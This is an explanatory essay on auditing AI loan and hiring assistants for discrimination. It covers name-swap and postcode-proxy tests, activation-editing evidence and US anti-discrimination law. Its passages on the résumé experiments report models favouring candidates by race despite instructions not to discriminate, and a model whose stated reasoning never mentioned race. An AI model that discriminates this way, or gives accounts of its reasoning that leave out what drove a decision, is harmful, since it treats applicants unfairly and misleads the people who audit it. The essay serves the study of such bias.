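Suppose the bank's engineers run a name-swap test on the loan assistant. The files differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests membership of group G or group H, and in the postcode. The engineers try each name with two postcodes.

| Name suggests | Postcode | Chance of "decline" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Group G | North | 40% |
| Group H | North | 40% |
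| Group G | South | 20% |
| Group H | South | 20% |

Swapping the name does not change the decision in either district. But if 80% of group G live in the North and 80% of group H live in the South, the assistant will decline 36% of group G and 24% of group H, even when the two groups' finances are the same. The audit misses this whole 12-point gap because it holds the postcode fixed. If the assistant infers an applicant's group from her postcode, the name adds no new information, and the postcode serves as a kind of backup that still indicates her original group when the name is swapped.

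Changing the postcode shifts the refusal rate by 20 points. Whether this is proxy discrimination depends on the definition. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) defines a proxy as something that a person's group influences and that we choose to treat as a stand-in for that group. A system discriminates by proxy if setting the proxy to a different value changes its decisions, so the assistant meets this definition.

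Others also ask why the proxy is useful. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Prince and Schwarcz count a case as proxy discrimination only if the proxy predicts the outcome because group membership is causally linked to the outcome. If people in the North default more often because employers discriminate against group G, using their postcode is proxy discrimination. If they default more often because the district floods, it arguably isn't. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys the competing definitions and concludes that there is no single clear one.

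Besides Prince and Schwarcz's question about the world, the engineers want to know whether the assistant treats "North" as a sign of group G or of something else. Karvonen and Marks had a similar problem when they removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse (historically Black institutions) or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, but a college can signal prestige as well as race. The researchers therefore used a separate set of examples to find the direction in the models' activations that distinguished Black from White people, and moved every activation to the neutral midpoint along it. The college gap shrank sharply, which is good evidence that the models had been inferring race. If the same kind of edit for group G cut the effect of the postcode from 20 points to 3, the engineers would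 have good evidence that the assistant had been inferring group membership. If the effect stayed at 20, the assistant would probably be using the postcode in some other way, and the 12-point gap would remain.

### Why a positive result does not establish the reason

Now suppose that swapping in a typical name from group G raises the chance of a refusal from 30% to 45%. With enough runs, the engineers can rule out random variation. But names convey more than group membership. Vohra and Ravikiran note that the names they used also suggested social class, which they could not separate from race. An odd or rare name might also have an effect of its own, which is why Young and Matthews used two names for each group. The engineers should use many names, include a placebo that swaps names within a group, and signal the group in other ways, such as membership of a community association.

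If the effect survives these checks, information about the group helped cause some refusals, but it may not have been the assistant's motivating reason. Training could have linked certain names with words about debt, so that the name raises the probability of "decline" without the assistant treating membership of group G as counting against anyone. The name would then be only an explanatory reason.

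The hiring results leave the same doubt. Names and colleges pushed the models in the same direction, and one internal edit reduced both effects, so race rather than spelling seems to have moved the models. They might have treated a candidate's being Black as a reason to interview her, perhaps to make up for discrimination elsewhere. Or they might have picked up an association in training that favoured her without treating her race as a reason. The gaps persisted even though every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. This fits an association slightly better, but models also fail to follow instructions for many other reasons.

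### Whether one can change only a person's group

All these tests assume that we can change someone's group and leave the rest of her as she was. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that this mistakenly treats race as a trait like skin colour. On her view, race is a social category made up of the positions, histories and meanings that a society attaches to people, so no "same person" is left once we take these away. She concludes that discrimination is a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does, so we can't first measure the effect of race and then ask whether it was wrong.

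In 2020, the philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied this to causal models of fairness. Such models draw an arrow from sex to, say, choice of department, treating the choice as an effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that patterns like these are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society. If so, the models wrongly represent a part of sex as its effect, and an intervention that changes sex but leaves those patterns alone makes no sense. It would fail Woodward's conditions however the file was edited.

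In the college experiment, the researcher has to decide who counts as the White counterpart of a Black graduate of Howard. If she changes only the name, she gets a White graduate of Howard, who is unusual in a way the original candidate was not. If she also changes the college, she has changed a qualification. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly argues that Kusner and colleagues' definition can't be applied until someone chooses which counterfactual worlds count and what makes one close to ours.

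Kusner and colleagues reply to the older claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat changing someone's race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For example, randomising the names on job applications changes the race an employer perceives.

That reply works better for a language model than for society at large. The assistant sees only the applicant's file, and the engineers can change the name in a file and count refusals. So the finding that the name raised the refusal rate by 15 points survives the objection, but the objection does undermine the idea that the experiment alone shows whether the assistant discriminated. That depends on what the name means and which other lines should have changed with it. The bank should therefore report which lines the engineers changed and why they left the others unchanged.

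### Mixed motives in United States law

American courts have had to decide how employment law applies when a forbidden reason and a legitimate one both favour the same decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating against people "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm had put off making Ann Hopkins a partner. Colleagues had complained that she was harsh with staff, and some had also objected that she was not feminine enough.

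The Supreme Court had no majority opinion. Four justices held that Hopkins had to show that her sex played a motivating part in the decision, and that the firm could then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. They explained that sex played a motivating part if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of the decision and answering truthfully, would have listed the candidate's being a woman among them. This is close to what philosophers call a motivating reason, and it assumes that the employer could answer truthfully. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for its reasoning on the 63 résumés, it never mentioned race or gender.

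Congress changed the rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employee now proves a violation by showing that a protected characteristic was "a motivating factor" in an employment decision, even if other factors contributed. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable, but a court can't award damages or order the employer to hire, reinstate or promote the employee. The court can still declare that the employer broke the law, grant some injunctions and award legal fees.

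In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court used the older but-for standard to hold that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion says the standard directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A decision can have several but-for causes, so an employer can't avoid liability by pointing to another one. Gorsuch gives the example of two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men. If the employer fires only the man for that attraction, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing.

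Justice Alito objected in dissent that the two employees differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. If we hold orientation fixed instead and compare a gay man with a lesbian, an employer who fires both treats them alike. The justices agreed on the facts but disagreed about what to hold fixed, a choice that Kohler-Hausmann says no test can settle.

The but-for and motivating-factor standards differ most in cases of overdetermination. Suppose an assistant that screens job applicants rejects anyone with a gap in employment and anyone from group G. An applicant from group G has such a gap. Changing the name that signals her group does not change the decision, so her group was not a but-for cause. It may still have been a motivating factor. Engineers can fill the gap in her record and then swap the name, which would show that her group was enough for a rejection by itself. But if the assistant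 stops reading at the first problem it finds, and the gap came first, her group did not contribute to this rejection. To show that it was a motivating factor, she would need evidence about how the assistant reached this decision.

Few people have had to prove such a case against a language model, but courts are hearing related claims. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

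The loan applicant would have a harder time than the job applicant, because the 1991 clause covers only employment practices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" race or sex, among other things, but has no motivating-factor clause. She could also sue under the 1866 federal statute that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as White citizens. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs under that statute must show that race was a but-for cause. If the assistant would have declined her for the two missed payments whatever her race, that claim fails, even if her race was one of the reasons.
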